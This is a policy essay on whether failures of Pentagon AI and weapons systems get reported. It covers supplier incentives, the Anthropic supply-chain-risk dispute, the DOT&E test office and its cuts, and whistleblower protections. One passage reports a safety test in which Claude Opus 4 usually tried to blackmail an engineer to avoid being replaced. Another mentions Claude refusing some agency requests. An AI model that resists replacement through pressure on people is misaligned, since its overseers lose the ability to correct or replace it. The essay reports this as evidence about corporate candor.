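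A buyer that depends on a single supplier has a reason to protect it. If a program office has no alternative, disclosing that the supplier's model is faulty also discloses that the office's own units lack a working tool. The supplier may also control the evidence. Toh and Ayoub question whether the Pentagon can always get the data it needs to monitor proprietary systems. They also report that industry leaders have gained influence over the rules for buying, testing and overseeing products in which they have a financial stake.

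Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, argues that the West has lost its ability to deter China because of excessive regulation and bureaucracy. If he is right, a test that delays a useful system also endangers soldiers, but that harm won't appear in incident reports.

### Who benefits from bad news

The people who have to rely on the equipment often have the strongest interest in candor, and an army at war can't protect a supplier's reputation for long. In 1967 American soldiers in Vietnam wrote home that their new M16 rifles jammed in combat, and a House subcommittee traced much of the trouble to the Army's change of gunpowder. More recently, Ukrainian forces found that autonomous drones from American start-ups made errors, were hard to repair and failed under fairly basic jamming, according to Toh and Ayoub. Ukraine has made limited use of them.

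Commanders share this interest, but they also have to answer to their superiors. *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), by Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the Army War College, reported that officers routinely certified training that had not taken place, because the Army required more than anyone could do. By an earlier count, the required training took 297 days, but only 256 days were available. Commanders in that position may sign a new AI incident form as a formality.

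Rival firms can also expose faults. In the early 2010s, some soldiers in Afghanistan asked for Palantir's software because they found the Army's own intelligence system slow and unreliable. Representative Duncan Hunter took up their complaint. In 2016 Palantir sued the Army and won a ruling that the Army had not properly considered commercial products. Palantir, then an outsider, benefited from reports of the Army system's failings. It now supplies Maven, so its competitors have an incentive to expose Maven's faults.

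The armed services also compete, and the political scientist Harvey Sapolsky has argued that their rivalry gives civilian leaders information they would not otherwise get. That information is not always reliable. In 1949 Cedric Worth, a civilian aide in the Navy Department, wrote an anonymous paper alleging corruption in the Air Force's purchase of the B-36 bomber. Congress investigated and found nothing to support the charges, and Worth admitted writing the paper. But in the same dispute, admirals reasonably questioned whether the bomber could get past modern fighters.

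Budget critics in Congress can also use failures, since each one supports the case for spending less or spending the money elsewhere. Members with a contractor's factory in their state or district have the opposite interest. Anduril, for example, chose a site in Ohio for a plant where it expects to employ more than 4,000 people. Local jobs may matter less than people assume. James Lindsay found in 1990 that ideology explained congressional votes on strategic weapons much better than local economic benefits did. But members can also help a local company without voting, for instance by not asking for its test results.

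### Near misses and the protection of reputations

Money isn't the only reason organizations keep quiet about failures. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan studied near misses with American nuclear weapons. The organization that controlled these weapons had as much reason as any to avoid accidents, and no accidental nuclear war or detonation occurred. But Sagan found many dangerous incidents and rather little learning from them.

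In November 1979, computers at the North American air defense command displayed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a test had reached the live warning screens. The command then built a separate test site to prevent a repeat. In June 1980, the computers again reported incoming missiles. To check its communication lines, the command constantly sent messages in the same format as real warnings, with zeros for the number of missiles, and a faulty chip had replaced some of the zeros. The separate test site had addressed one cause of false warnings but left the risky message design in place.

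Sagan traced such limited learning to several obstacles:

- A near miss is ambiguous. Officials can call it evidence of danger, or they can say that the crew caught the error and the system worked.
- People who fear blame send incomplete reports upward.
- Leaders prefer explanations that protect the organization, and an operator's mistake is usually less embarrassing than a bad design.
- Secrecy keeps other units and outside critics from comparing incidents.

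The sergeant who deletes eleven wrong labels could encounter all of them. After a few such corrections, officers may trust the model and sergeant together more than before.

Berkeley researchers Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts were more optimistic. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other hazardous operations that had very few serious accidents, which they called high-reliability organizations. They credited overlapping checks, constant training, leaders who put safety first and a willingness to let junior people stop the work. Carriers stayed reliable even though sailors rotated off the ship every few years. Rochlin and colleagues thought the turnover helped in some ways, because it kept the crew constantly training.

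Martin Landau and Donald Chisholm describe an example of rewarded candor on the carrier Carl Vinson. A seaman reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land until someone found the tool. The next day, they commended the seaman at a ceremony on deck.

La Porte replied to Sagan in 1994 that the Berkeley group had never claimed that good organization could rule out accidents. The group had described how some organizations achieved an unusually good record, without promising that others could copy it or that it would last. On this reading, the two sides disagree less than Sagan suggested. Both accept that an organization can learn from near misses if it hears about them, but they differ over how often it will.

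The carrier crew had an incentive for candor that many AI programs lack, because a lost tool visibly endangers shipmates within minutes. When a targeting model mislabels a bus, the people at risk may be foreigners whom the crew will never meet. Even danger to one's own side doesn't always prompt quick action, since the Army was slow to fix Patriot's problems identifying friendly aircraft.

### The AI contracts of 2025 and 2026

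In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded four $200 million agreements, one each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The money was modest for companies of their size, but the agreements brought prestige and a start in a growing market.

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 9, 2026 then made speed the priority. It said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment, meaning imperfect control over how models behave. Suppliers would have to be able to install their newest models within 30 days of public release. A company that finds a fault in a new model and wants two months to fix it would therefore seem a worse supplier than one that hasn't checked for faults. The strategy also required every contract for AI services to allow "any lawful use."

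The eight companies that joined the classified networks in May 2026 accepted "lawful operational use" of their technology. Vincent reported that they were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Reflection, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX had by then absorbed xAI, so of the four developers from 2025, only Anthropic was missing from the list.

### The break with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over permitted uses of Claude, not over a reported failure. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025, during talks about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. The company dropped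 most but kept those two. Toh and Ayoub link the standoff to Claude's reported use in the American operation that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, but the two sides were arguing over terms before then.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that the company's limits came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes." Anthropic thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. It argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law never addressed. It also said that abandoning the limits would betray its founders' purpose in starting the company. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they could not agree.

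The Pentagon answered that a private company should not decide how the military uses lawful tools. Michael said Anthropic had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He also wrote that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active operations, and he warned that a hostile company might alter or disable its model. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses.

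On February 26 Amodei publicly refused. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, no other American company had received this designation as of September 2026.

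Hegseth relied on two statutes, and courts have reached opposite conclusions about them. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a hearing. She found that Anthropic cannot access or change a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and noted that the government had conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. She struck down the first designation and the ban on contractors dealing with the company, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

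On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

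Neither case is over. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear its case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against an earlier order in the California case was also unresolved in October. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from purchases covered by the second designation. By September it had moved about 90 percent of its classified work to other models, according to Michael.

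### What suppliers may learn from it

The dispute did not start with a failure report, so it does not show that the Pentagon punishes companies for reporting failures. Telling a program office that a model misidentifies buses does not require a company to refuse any order. The California record includes an example of a routine fix. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, found that Claude refused some of its requests because the agency was using the commercial version. Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency to solve the problem, and nothing in the record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the result.

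But the government's lawyers later brought up that incident repeatedly in their case against Anthropic. Another supplier might conclude that a fault it admits and repairs could be used as evidence against it in a later dispute about something else.

Michael's complaint about Anthropic's questions could be even more discouraging. It referred to a remark an unnamed Anthropic executive made to another software vendor. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government's record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the task or had a moral or legal objection. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use. Asking is one of the few ways developers on classified networks can learn of a failure, because they see little of what their models do, and a cautious company may now ask less.

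Frankness about a model's limits could also count against its maker in court. At the hearing in May, two of the Washington judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor might together be enough to justify the label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Because every large model is somewhat unpredictable, whether a supplier avoids the label would then depend heavily on whether officials trust it, and a company that publicizes problems may lose that trust.

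The size of the penalty also matters. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, but the company feared that the full set of restrictions would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

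The Pentagon can reply that it punished a refusal and a public pressure campaign, and that a supplier who reports faults privately has nothing to fear. Lin's findings partly support this, because the private talks stayed respectful and the threats came only after the dispute reached the press. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. If suppliers distinguish between private reporting and public pressure, as the Pentagon would want, they will keep telling program offices about faults and stop telling anyone else.

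### When candor pays

AI developers regularly publish unflattering facts about their own products. In May 2025, Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4 described a fictional test scenario in which the model usually tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Publishing the result evidently didn't disqualify the company from its Pentagon agreement, which it won two months later. It had also received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

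The same round of contracts suggests that candor may not have helped much either. Six days before the Pentagon announced them, xAI's Grok chatbot praised Adolf Hitler in public posts. The company apologized, but it had just released a new model, Grok 4, without a safety report, and did not publish one until August. Its contract had the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's. This is weak evidence that the Pentagon did not pay extra for openness, because it may have settled the terms before either event.

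Developers also publish safety reports to recruit researchers, reassure commercial customers and describe a problem in their own words before a critic does. They choose the tests themselves, and the reports usually cover the commercial version of a model, which may behave differently from the one on a classified network. An embarrassing result from a staged test is much easier to publish than a mistake that hurt a customer.

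Medicine offers better evidence that admitting real harm can benefit an institution. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new legal claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the policy may not explain the whole drop. The result also may not carry over to defense, because the family of someone killed by a faulty targeting model, unlike an injured patient, can seldom sue anyone.

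Within a defense program, candor is most reliably rewarded when the fault would come out anyway and early repair is cheap. Having several suppliers should also help. Michael has called the Pentagon's earlier dependence on a single model a mistake. He told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. He gave no error rates, and he was criticizing a supplier that the department was already removing. Still, an office with three models can drop a bad one without leaving its units without a model, so it has less reason to hide that model's mistakes. The suppliers may have more reason to hide their own models' mistakes, because each supplier is now easier to replace.

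## Do official test reports bring AI failures to light?

Program managers and contractors can both lose money when a fault becomes known. In 1983 Congress created a Pentagon office that neither buys nor sells weapons, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), to find out whether weapons work and report its findings. For years anyone could read its annual reports online, and reporters used them to write about faults in aircraft, ships and missiles. The latest report contains much less information on AI, and in July 2026 the office removed the links to the whole series from its public website.

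### The Sergeant York gun

One reason for creating the office was an early attempt at automated targeting. Around 1980 the US Army wanted an anti-aircraft gun that could keep up with its tanks. Ford Aerospace put two 40-millimeter guns on a tank chassis and added a fighter jet's radar and a computer to identify aircraft, rank them by threat and aim the guns. The Army named the weapon the Sergeant York.

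The journalist Gregg Easterbrook reported that at a demonstration in 1982, the guns swung toward a stand full of American and British officers, who dived for cover. A company manager blamed water that had got into the electronics when someone washed the vehicle, and the Army continued the program.

The following year the Senate voted 91 to 5 to create DOT&E because of scandals over the Sergeant York and the M16 rifles that jammed in the Vietnam War, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The director would report to both the secretary of defense and Congress, so that legislators no longer had to rely on the service that wanted the weapon. Congress added tests with live ammunition to the office's duties in 1986, after a dispute over the Army's Bradley vehicle.

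In 1985 soldiers used the Sergeant York in realistic trials. The first director, John Krings, concluded that it was better than the gun it was meant to replace, but that it did not protect troops adequately and broke down too often. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled it that August, after the Army had spent about $1.8 billion. A stand full of officers had seen the gun malfunction three years earlier, but that had little effect. The fault became a reason to stop the program only after a realistic trial and a review by an evaluator with no stake in it.

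### How a test result travels

Suppose the target-recognition model that mislabeled the buses belonged to a major weapons program. The contractor would first test it on images of its own choosing. Government engineers would then run developmental tests to check whether the model met its specification, such as a required accuracy on an agreed set of images.

Operational testing comes next. The Army's test agency would give the drone to an ordinary unit to use against a mock enemy. DOT&E has to approve the plan beforehand, and its staff usually watch. At this stage an evaluator could insist on a range with parked buses. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office approved 87 test plans from October 2024 through September 2025. It rejected one test plan and one program's master plan, in both cases because the program lacked the resources to check that its simulations were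 realistic.

DOT&E then judges whether a unit equipped with the system can do its job (effectiveness), whether the system is reliable and usable enough (suitability), and whether it can withstand attack, including cyberattack (survivability). The director sends an evaluation to the secretary and Congress, and may classify some or all of it. A major program may not enter full-rate production until the defense committees receive that evaluation. The law requires only a report, so the Pentagon can go ahead with a weapon the director has criticized, though CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* calls this step a sign-off.

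The annual report comes last, with a few pages on each program. By then the eleven mislabeled buses might have become a sentence about errors in cluttered terrain, or the details might be in a classified annex. But even a short public entry can put pressure on a program. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's head of acquisition under President Biden, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025) that after the report comes out, the press picks it up and Congress pays attention. He doubted that the Air Force's own testers would have enough clout to get a fault repaired.

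### What readers can learn from the fiscal 2025 report

DOT&E's March 2026 report is often blunt. According to its entry on the F-35 fighter, the program fielded no new combat capability during the year, and the latest software for the newest aircraft was unsuitable for operational testing. Across all programs, DOT&E was able to judge the effectiveness of 11 systems and found four of them (36 percent) effective, compared with 53 percent over the previous nine years.

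That drop is less alarming than it looks, because even if the true rate had stayed at 53 percent, a batch of 11 systems would include four or fewer effective ones about one time in five. The lack of data is more worrying. In 10 of the year's 28 system evaluations, the evaluators had too little data to judge at least one of the three qualities.

Several programs with some autonomy have entries, including the Navy's MQ-25 refueling drone and the Army's air-launched drones. There is no entry for the Maven Smart System, Next Generation Command and Control, or the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside fighters. GenAI.mil has no entry either, but it opened to users only after the fiscal year ended. Elsewhere, AI appears mostly in plans and side projects.

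| Where AI appears | What a reader learns | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Language models that summarize documents for the North American air defense and Northern commands | Staff tried out written procedures meant to keep time savings from costing accuracy | How often the summaries were wrong |
| An autonomous Army transport vehicle | Testers can imitate enemy lasers that disrupt its sensors | Results, since the tests had yet to take place |
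| Robotic and autonomous systems for naval headquarters | A first field trial took place in the summer of 2025 | How the systems performed |
| The survivability of AI systems | DOT&E completed work on this for a Senate committee | The findings |

None of this is necessarily concealment, since the first Collaborative Combat Aircraft flew only in August 2025 and operational testers had little to evaluate. But the public hears about the aircraft from the people who want it to succeed. The Air Force announced on December 1, 2026, that one of the jets had fired a missile over the Mojave Desert, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). The Air Force would have less reason to announce any earlier shots that went wrong.

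A chemical weapons detector may be the report's closest parallel to the target-recognition model, although DOT&E does not describe the detector as AI. Its software decides whether a vapor is dangerous, so it can miss a real attack or raise a false alarm. Soldiers and other users finished testing the detector in August 2024, and the program then changed the algorithms to detect more and raise fewer false alarms. In July 2025 DOT&E took the detector off its oversight list because development had stabilized. But the program had not finished retesting, and soldiers were not due to check the changes until late 2025. The entry gives no false-alarm rate for either version.

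### One entry, two years running

Comparing an entry with the previous year's can show whether anyone acted on a warning. The entry on digital modernization covers the office software, cloud services and login systems that much of the department uses. AI tools on the same networks rely on services like these, though the services themselves are not AI. Poor control over users was one of the faults in the Army's command network.

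In fiscal 2024 testers ran a cyber test of the office software on the secret network. DOT&E put the results in a classified report in December 2024, so the public entry records that the test happened but not how it went. In fiscal 2025 the only realistic test of any modernization project was a cyber assessment of the version for sensitive unclassified data. Staff shortages kept DOT&E from observing it.

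DOT&E then repeated four recommendations from the year before: trained managers, a test strategy for every funded project, money for the testers, and test cyberattacks as realistic as an enemy's. The agency that runs many of these services did not pay for operational tests of the login system in fiscal 2025, and does not intend to pay for tests of the hubs that connect the services' separate login systems. When an agency controls the testers' funding, failures can go unreported without anyone suppressing a result, because the agency can decline to pay for the test. It may decline only because it has other uses for the money.

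Anyone who reads both years' entries can tell that the department did not act on warnings, and could ask why. The entries do not show whether the networks are secure, and some of that information has to stay secret.

### The cuts of May 2025

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its civilian staff to 30, end all contractor support within about a week and drop any work the law did not require. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the consequences in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on June 30. According to Military Times (2026), GAO found that the office had gone from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30, then back up to 45 by September 2025.

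Press reports at the time gave different figures, mainly because they counted different things. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported a cut from about 94 people to 46, made up of 30 civilians, 15 people in uniform and one senior executive, whereas GAO left military staff out of its figures. CBS News reported a cut from 118 civilians to 30. Starting figures can also differ because some authorized posts are empty. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that only 106 of the 126 were filled. The figure of 94 is still too low for the whole staff, so it was probably an old or partial count. The 45 civilian posts of September 2025 are close to the 46 in the press by coincidence.

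GAO's appendix lists only 89 posts for May 2025. The missing 37 may have belonged to two directorates that Hegseth's reorganization abolished. One of them handled emerging technologies and likely employed people who knew how to test AI.

The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. In previous years it had held between 237 and 266. These totals include programs that DOT&E oversees only for live-fire testing. The number under oversight for operational testing fell from 251 to 152, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. Some removals were routine, because the Pentagon had finished testing a program, canceled it or merged it with another. In other cases DOT&E decided that oversight was no longer necessary.

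Even with the shorter list, each person has more programs to watch. There were about two programs for every civilian post before the cuts, nearly six just after them, and almost four once the number of posts had recovered to 45. Staff who assess individual programs told GAO that they had taken on more programs, programs in unfamiliar fields, or both. They also had trouble getting test data for about two months because the Institute for Defense Analyses, which managed the data, had its contract stopped. They believed that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. GAO did not identify a case of this, but such a case would be harder to find with fewer evaluators.

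### The Pentagon's case and the replies

Hegseth called much of DOT&E's work redundant or nonessential and said it slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. The Pentagon added that the change would return the office to the oversight role Congress intended and place more trust in the services, which have their own test agencies. Hegseth made the broader argument in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

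This argument has some merit, since a weapon that arrives two years late protects nobody in the meantime. Frank Kendall, the former Pentagon acquisition chief, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office was valuable but burdensome, that its scope had grown, and that scaling it back might make some sense.

Critics replied that the cuts went much too far. Robert Behler, who led the office in Trump's first term, doubted that 30 people could do what the law requires, including the annual report, which ran to 498 pages for 2024. Greg Zacharias, the office's former chief scientist, suspected, without offering direct evidence, that the cuts were meant to protect fast-moving programs such as the Golden Dome missile shield. He summed up their effect as "No testers, no failures." LaPlante argued that the need for outside experts would grow as weapons came to depend more on AI and complex software.

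The savings equal about 0.02 percent of the $1.5 trillion budget the Pentagon proposed for 2027. The argument about speed deserves more weight, but leaders who want to accept more acquisition risk need to know how much they are accepting, and measuring that risk was the office's job. Congress seems to have had similar doubts. It required the Pentagon to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its duties, and ordered a report on the effects of the reorganization within 60 days of passing the 2026 spending act. The Pentagon had not delivered that report by May 2026.

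### Reports behind an access card

DOT&E had begun restricting its reports before Hegseth took office. In late 2021, when Lloyd Austin was defense secretary, the office planned to issue a fuller edition marked controlled unclassified information and a less detailed one for the public. Defense Daily's *Warren Criticizes Pentagon's Decision To Limit Details In Public Report* describes Senator Elizabeth Warren's objection that this could make faults harder to fix.

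On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports. Readers now need a Common Access Card, which the Pentagon issues to its own personnel and some contractors. The office's director, Amy Henninger, ordered the change, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*. A defense official explained the change by saying that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities from the collection, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

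AI makes it easier to piece together many small facts, so this is a reasonable worry about future reports, but it is a poor reason to hide old ones, which any competent intelligence service will have copied long ago. The restriction also didn't work well. POGO found on August 17 that anyone who knew the files' addresses could still open many of them, and it made its own archive of those files.

The legal case for the restriction also looks weak. If the annual report is classified or controlled, the director must at the same time give Congress a version that is neither classified nor controlled. Another statute requires the Pentagon to post reports of this kind on a public website. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the collection. Congress can still get the reports in the meantime, so the restriction mainly affects journalists, researchers and voters, who apply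 much of the pressure LaPlante described.

### Why AI is harder to report on

Official test reports suit equipment that stays the same for years, but software changes faster than that. Testers examined new billing functions in the military's electronic health record in fiscal 2023, and DOT&E issued its evaluation in February 2025, at least 16 months later. The evaluators found that the software did not work for the whole billing process. By the time the evaluation came out, the program had dealt with several of the findings. The annual report that summarized them came out 13 months after the evaluation.

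The Pentagon has a 30-day goal for installing new models, so it could replace a general-purpose model several times in such a period. A contractor could then truthfully dismiss any bad result as out of date. Good results would be out of date too, though a contractor has less reason to point that out.

DOT&E wants to collect data throughout a system's life, including after troops start using it, and to build diagnostic tools into software. This would suit AI much better than a single large trial, but it would also require people who can analyze a constant flow of data. DOT&E lists software integration and data analysis among the skills it needs to measure the risks of AI systems.

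Test results also depend heavily on conditions. Suppose the Army wants to be 95 percent confident that a model mistakes civilian vehicles for launchers less than 1 percent of the time. Testers would need about 300 independent trials without a mistake, because a model with a 1 percent error rate would have just under a 5 percent chance (0.99^300) of making none. Those trials would cover only one set of conditions, and five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather and three times of day make 60 sets. Testing each to the same standard would take about 18,000 trials.

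Recorded or simulated video can supply many of these trials cheaply, as long as someone has checked that it resembles what the drone will see. DOT&E rejected the two plans in fiscal 2025 because they lacked such checks. Video also can't show what a tired crew does with a wrong label, so some trials still need soldiers. In practice, testers will cover only some conditions, and readers won't be able to tell which ones from a one-word verdict such as "effective."

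### Programs that never reach the list

DOT&E's work depends on its oversight list. Programs qualify if they are expensive enough to count as major, if Congress or the Pentagon's leaders take a strong interest in them, or if they provide an important combat capability. The four AI agreements of 2025, at up to $200 million each, were too small to qualify by cost. When the department buys AI as a subscription or adds it to a system troops already use, there may be no new weapons program to put on the list. The director can add such purchases under the other criteria, but each one adds work for a small staff.

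Rapid acquisition pathways are a larger gap. Congress created the middle tier of acquisition in 2015 to let the services build a prototype or field a product within about five years, without many of the usual steps. Programs on this route fall outside DOT&E's formal mandate unless its director designates them. In fiscal 2024 Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million to oversee more of them. As of February 2026, its oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 such programs.

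The services can run their own trials of programs that are not on the list, but those trials have no outside evaluator with a duty to report to Congress. Some of the other 95 or so efforts may be too small or too early for an operational test. DOT&E's staff, whose office had just lost most of its posts, told GAO they were concerned that the services could use the middle tier to avoid testing requirements. GAO did not report a case in which a service had done so deliberately.

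A manager who picks the middle tier because it is faster also gets less outside scrutiny, even if the service did not intend that. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to require DOT&E to oversee middle-tier and classified programs in some form. To cover AI, the requirement would have to extend further, because many AI tools enter service as subscriptions or updates.

Disclosure rules can't make up for a missing test. If the brigade received the target-recognition model as an update to a drone it already had, nobody may have run an operational test of the model. A legislator who asked for the test report would then be told, truthfully, that none exists.

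## What happens to people who report failures?

If nobody has formally tested the target-recognition model, only a few people may have evidence of its faults, such as the sergeant at the screen, a civilian in the program office or an engineer at the contractor. American law forbids retaliation against each of them for certain reports, known as protected disclosures. The rules differ for each, and anyone who reports to the wrong person or office can lose protection even if the report is true.

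### Who may tell whom

| Who is speaking | Who may hear an unclassified report | If the report is classified | Who investigates retaliation | What the person can win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service member | The chain of command, an inspector general, a member of Congress, military investigators or auditors | The same people, if cleared to hear it | The Pentagon's or a service's inspector general | A corrected record, through a military board; no damages |
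| Civilian employee | Anyone, unless a statute forbids release | An inspector general, the Office of Special Counsel and, within limits, Congress | Mostly the Office of Special Counsel | The job back, back pay and damages, from a federal board or the courts |
| Contractor's employee | Congress, an inspector general, congressional auditors, contract overseers, law enforcement, the company's own investigators | The same people, if cleared to hear it | The Pentagon's inspector general | The job back, back pay and damages; a jury trial if the Pentagon refuses or delays |
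| Intelligence worker | Superiors, an inspector general, or the intelligence committees by a set procedure | The same people, by secure means | The agency's or the Pentagon's inspector general | The job or clearance back, if the agency's head agrees |

The Military Whistleblower Protection Act applies to the sergeant. Government Accountability Project's *Truth-Telling in the Military* (2026), a guide from a nonprofit that represents whistleblowers, explains that the act covers reports of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, and "substantial and specific" dangers to public health or safety. The sergeant doesn't have to be right, as long as a peer with the same knowledge could reasonably have reached the same conclusion. An officer who retaliates, for instance with a bad evaluation or a transfer, can face up to three years' confinement.

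A report about the mislabeled buses would probably qualify, though an officer could argue that a wrong label in an exercise endangered nobody. The danger must be more than theoretical, but it need not have injured anyone yet. The sergeant would have a stronger case with evidence that the contractor had lied about the model's accuracy, because that report would allege lawbreaking.

Civilian employees can report to the widest range of people, including journalists if the information is unclassified and no statute forbids its release. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a journalist about a plan to cut protection on flights. The government had fired him for breaking its rules on sensitive information, but the Court held that an agency's regulation does not remove whistleblower protection. Civilians may therefore be protected when they disclose information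 marked "controlled unclassified", though they might not be if a statute on weapons data forbids the disclosure.

Intelligence workers have the weakest remedies. They can take an "urgent concern" to Congress through an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to pass it on to the intelligence committees. But in 2019 the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld a complaint that the inspector general had found credible and urgent.

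People in all four groups are vulnerable to losing their security clearance, which usually means losing their job too. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the board hearing civilian employees' appeals may not review whether a decision to revoke a clearance was justified. Officials may not revoke a clearance in retaliation, and inspectors general sometimes find that they have tried to. In *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation* (2024), the Pentagon's inspector general found that a Navy official at a cyberwarfare unit had retaliated against an employee by recommending that the employee's access to classified information be revoked.

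### Why the press may not hear secrets

None of these laws protects someone who gives classified information to a reporter. An inspector general can hear the full account and keep it secret, but enemies can read anything a newspaper publishes. Employees also see only part of a program, and may not realize that a detail about one drone reveals something about another.

The Espionage Act makes no exception for people who want to expose wrongdoing. Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, gave a journalist documents about American drone strikes. According to one document, nearly nine in ten people killed by the strikes over five months in Afghanistan were not the intended targets. In 2021 a judge sentenced Hale to 45 months in prison.

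The main argument against such a strict rule is that the people authorized to receive reports may do nothing, or may answer to the people who made the mistake. The public learned from officials who were not authorized to speak why the school in Minab was on a target list, while Congress was still waiting for the Pentagon's report. An employee who thinks a document is classified only to prevent embarrassment can challenge the classification, but would take a serious risk by giving the document to a reporter before winning that challenge.

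### The colonel and the Bradley

In the early 1980s, the Army was buying the Bradley fighting vehicle, which carried infantry, fuel, ammunition and missiles behind largely aluminum armor. James Burton, an Air Force colonel on the Pentagon's testing staff, wanted testers to fire Soviet-style weapons at Bradleys loaded for battle. He accused the Army of arranging its trials to avoid bad results, for example by filling fuel tanks with water. His memos to superiors also reached members of Congress and the press.

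The Army replied that everyone knew an antitank weapon could penetrate a light armored vehicle, so destroying fully loaded ones would teach engineers little. It preferred to test parts first and use the results to predict how the whole vehicle would respond. This was a reasonable way to find out why armor fails, but it could miss how fuel, ammunition and crew interact in a fire.

The Air Force ordered Burton to Alaska, then withdrew the order after members of Congress objected. In 1986 it offered him another transfer or retirement, and he retired. That year, Congress required realistic live-fire tests of major vehicles and weapons. The Army added liners inside the Bradley to catch fragments, strengthened its armor and changed how crews stored ammunition.

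Burton had no whistleblower statute to rely on, because Congress did not pass one for the military until 1988. Today the law would protect his memos to superiors and legislators, but not any he gave to reporters.

### The engineer and the decoys

Nira Schwartz worked on software much closer to a target-recognition model. In 1995 the contractor TRW hired her to work on missile interceptor software that used infrared sensor data to tell a nuclear warhead from decoys flying beside it in space. Schwartz concluded that the software did this far less reliably than TRW claimed and urged her superiors to tell the government. TRW fired her within about six months of hiring her.

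In 1996 she sued TRW under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a contractor on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. TRW denied her allegations and said the software worked.

The Pentagon's criminal investigators asked outside experts to examine the software. One panel, which included scientists from federally funded laboratories, reported that the software had weaknesses but was well designed and worked properly. The panel expected it to succeed in an upcoming test if the targets behaved as predicted. That condition matters because an enemy would try to make the targets behave differently. The Justice Department declined to join Schwartz's suit in 1999, and she took her story to The New York Times the following year.

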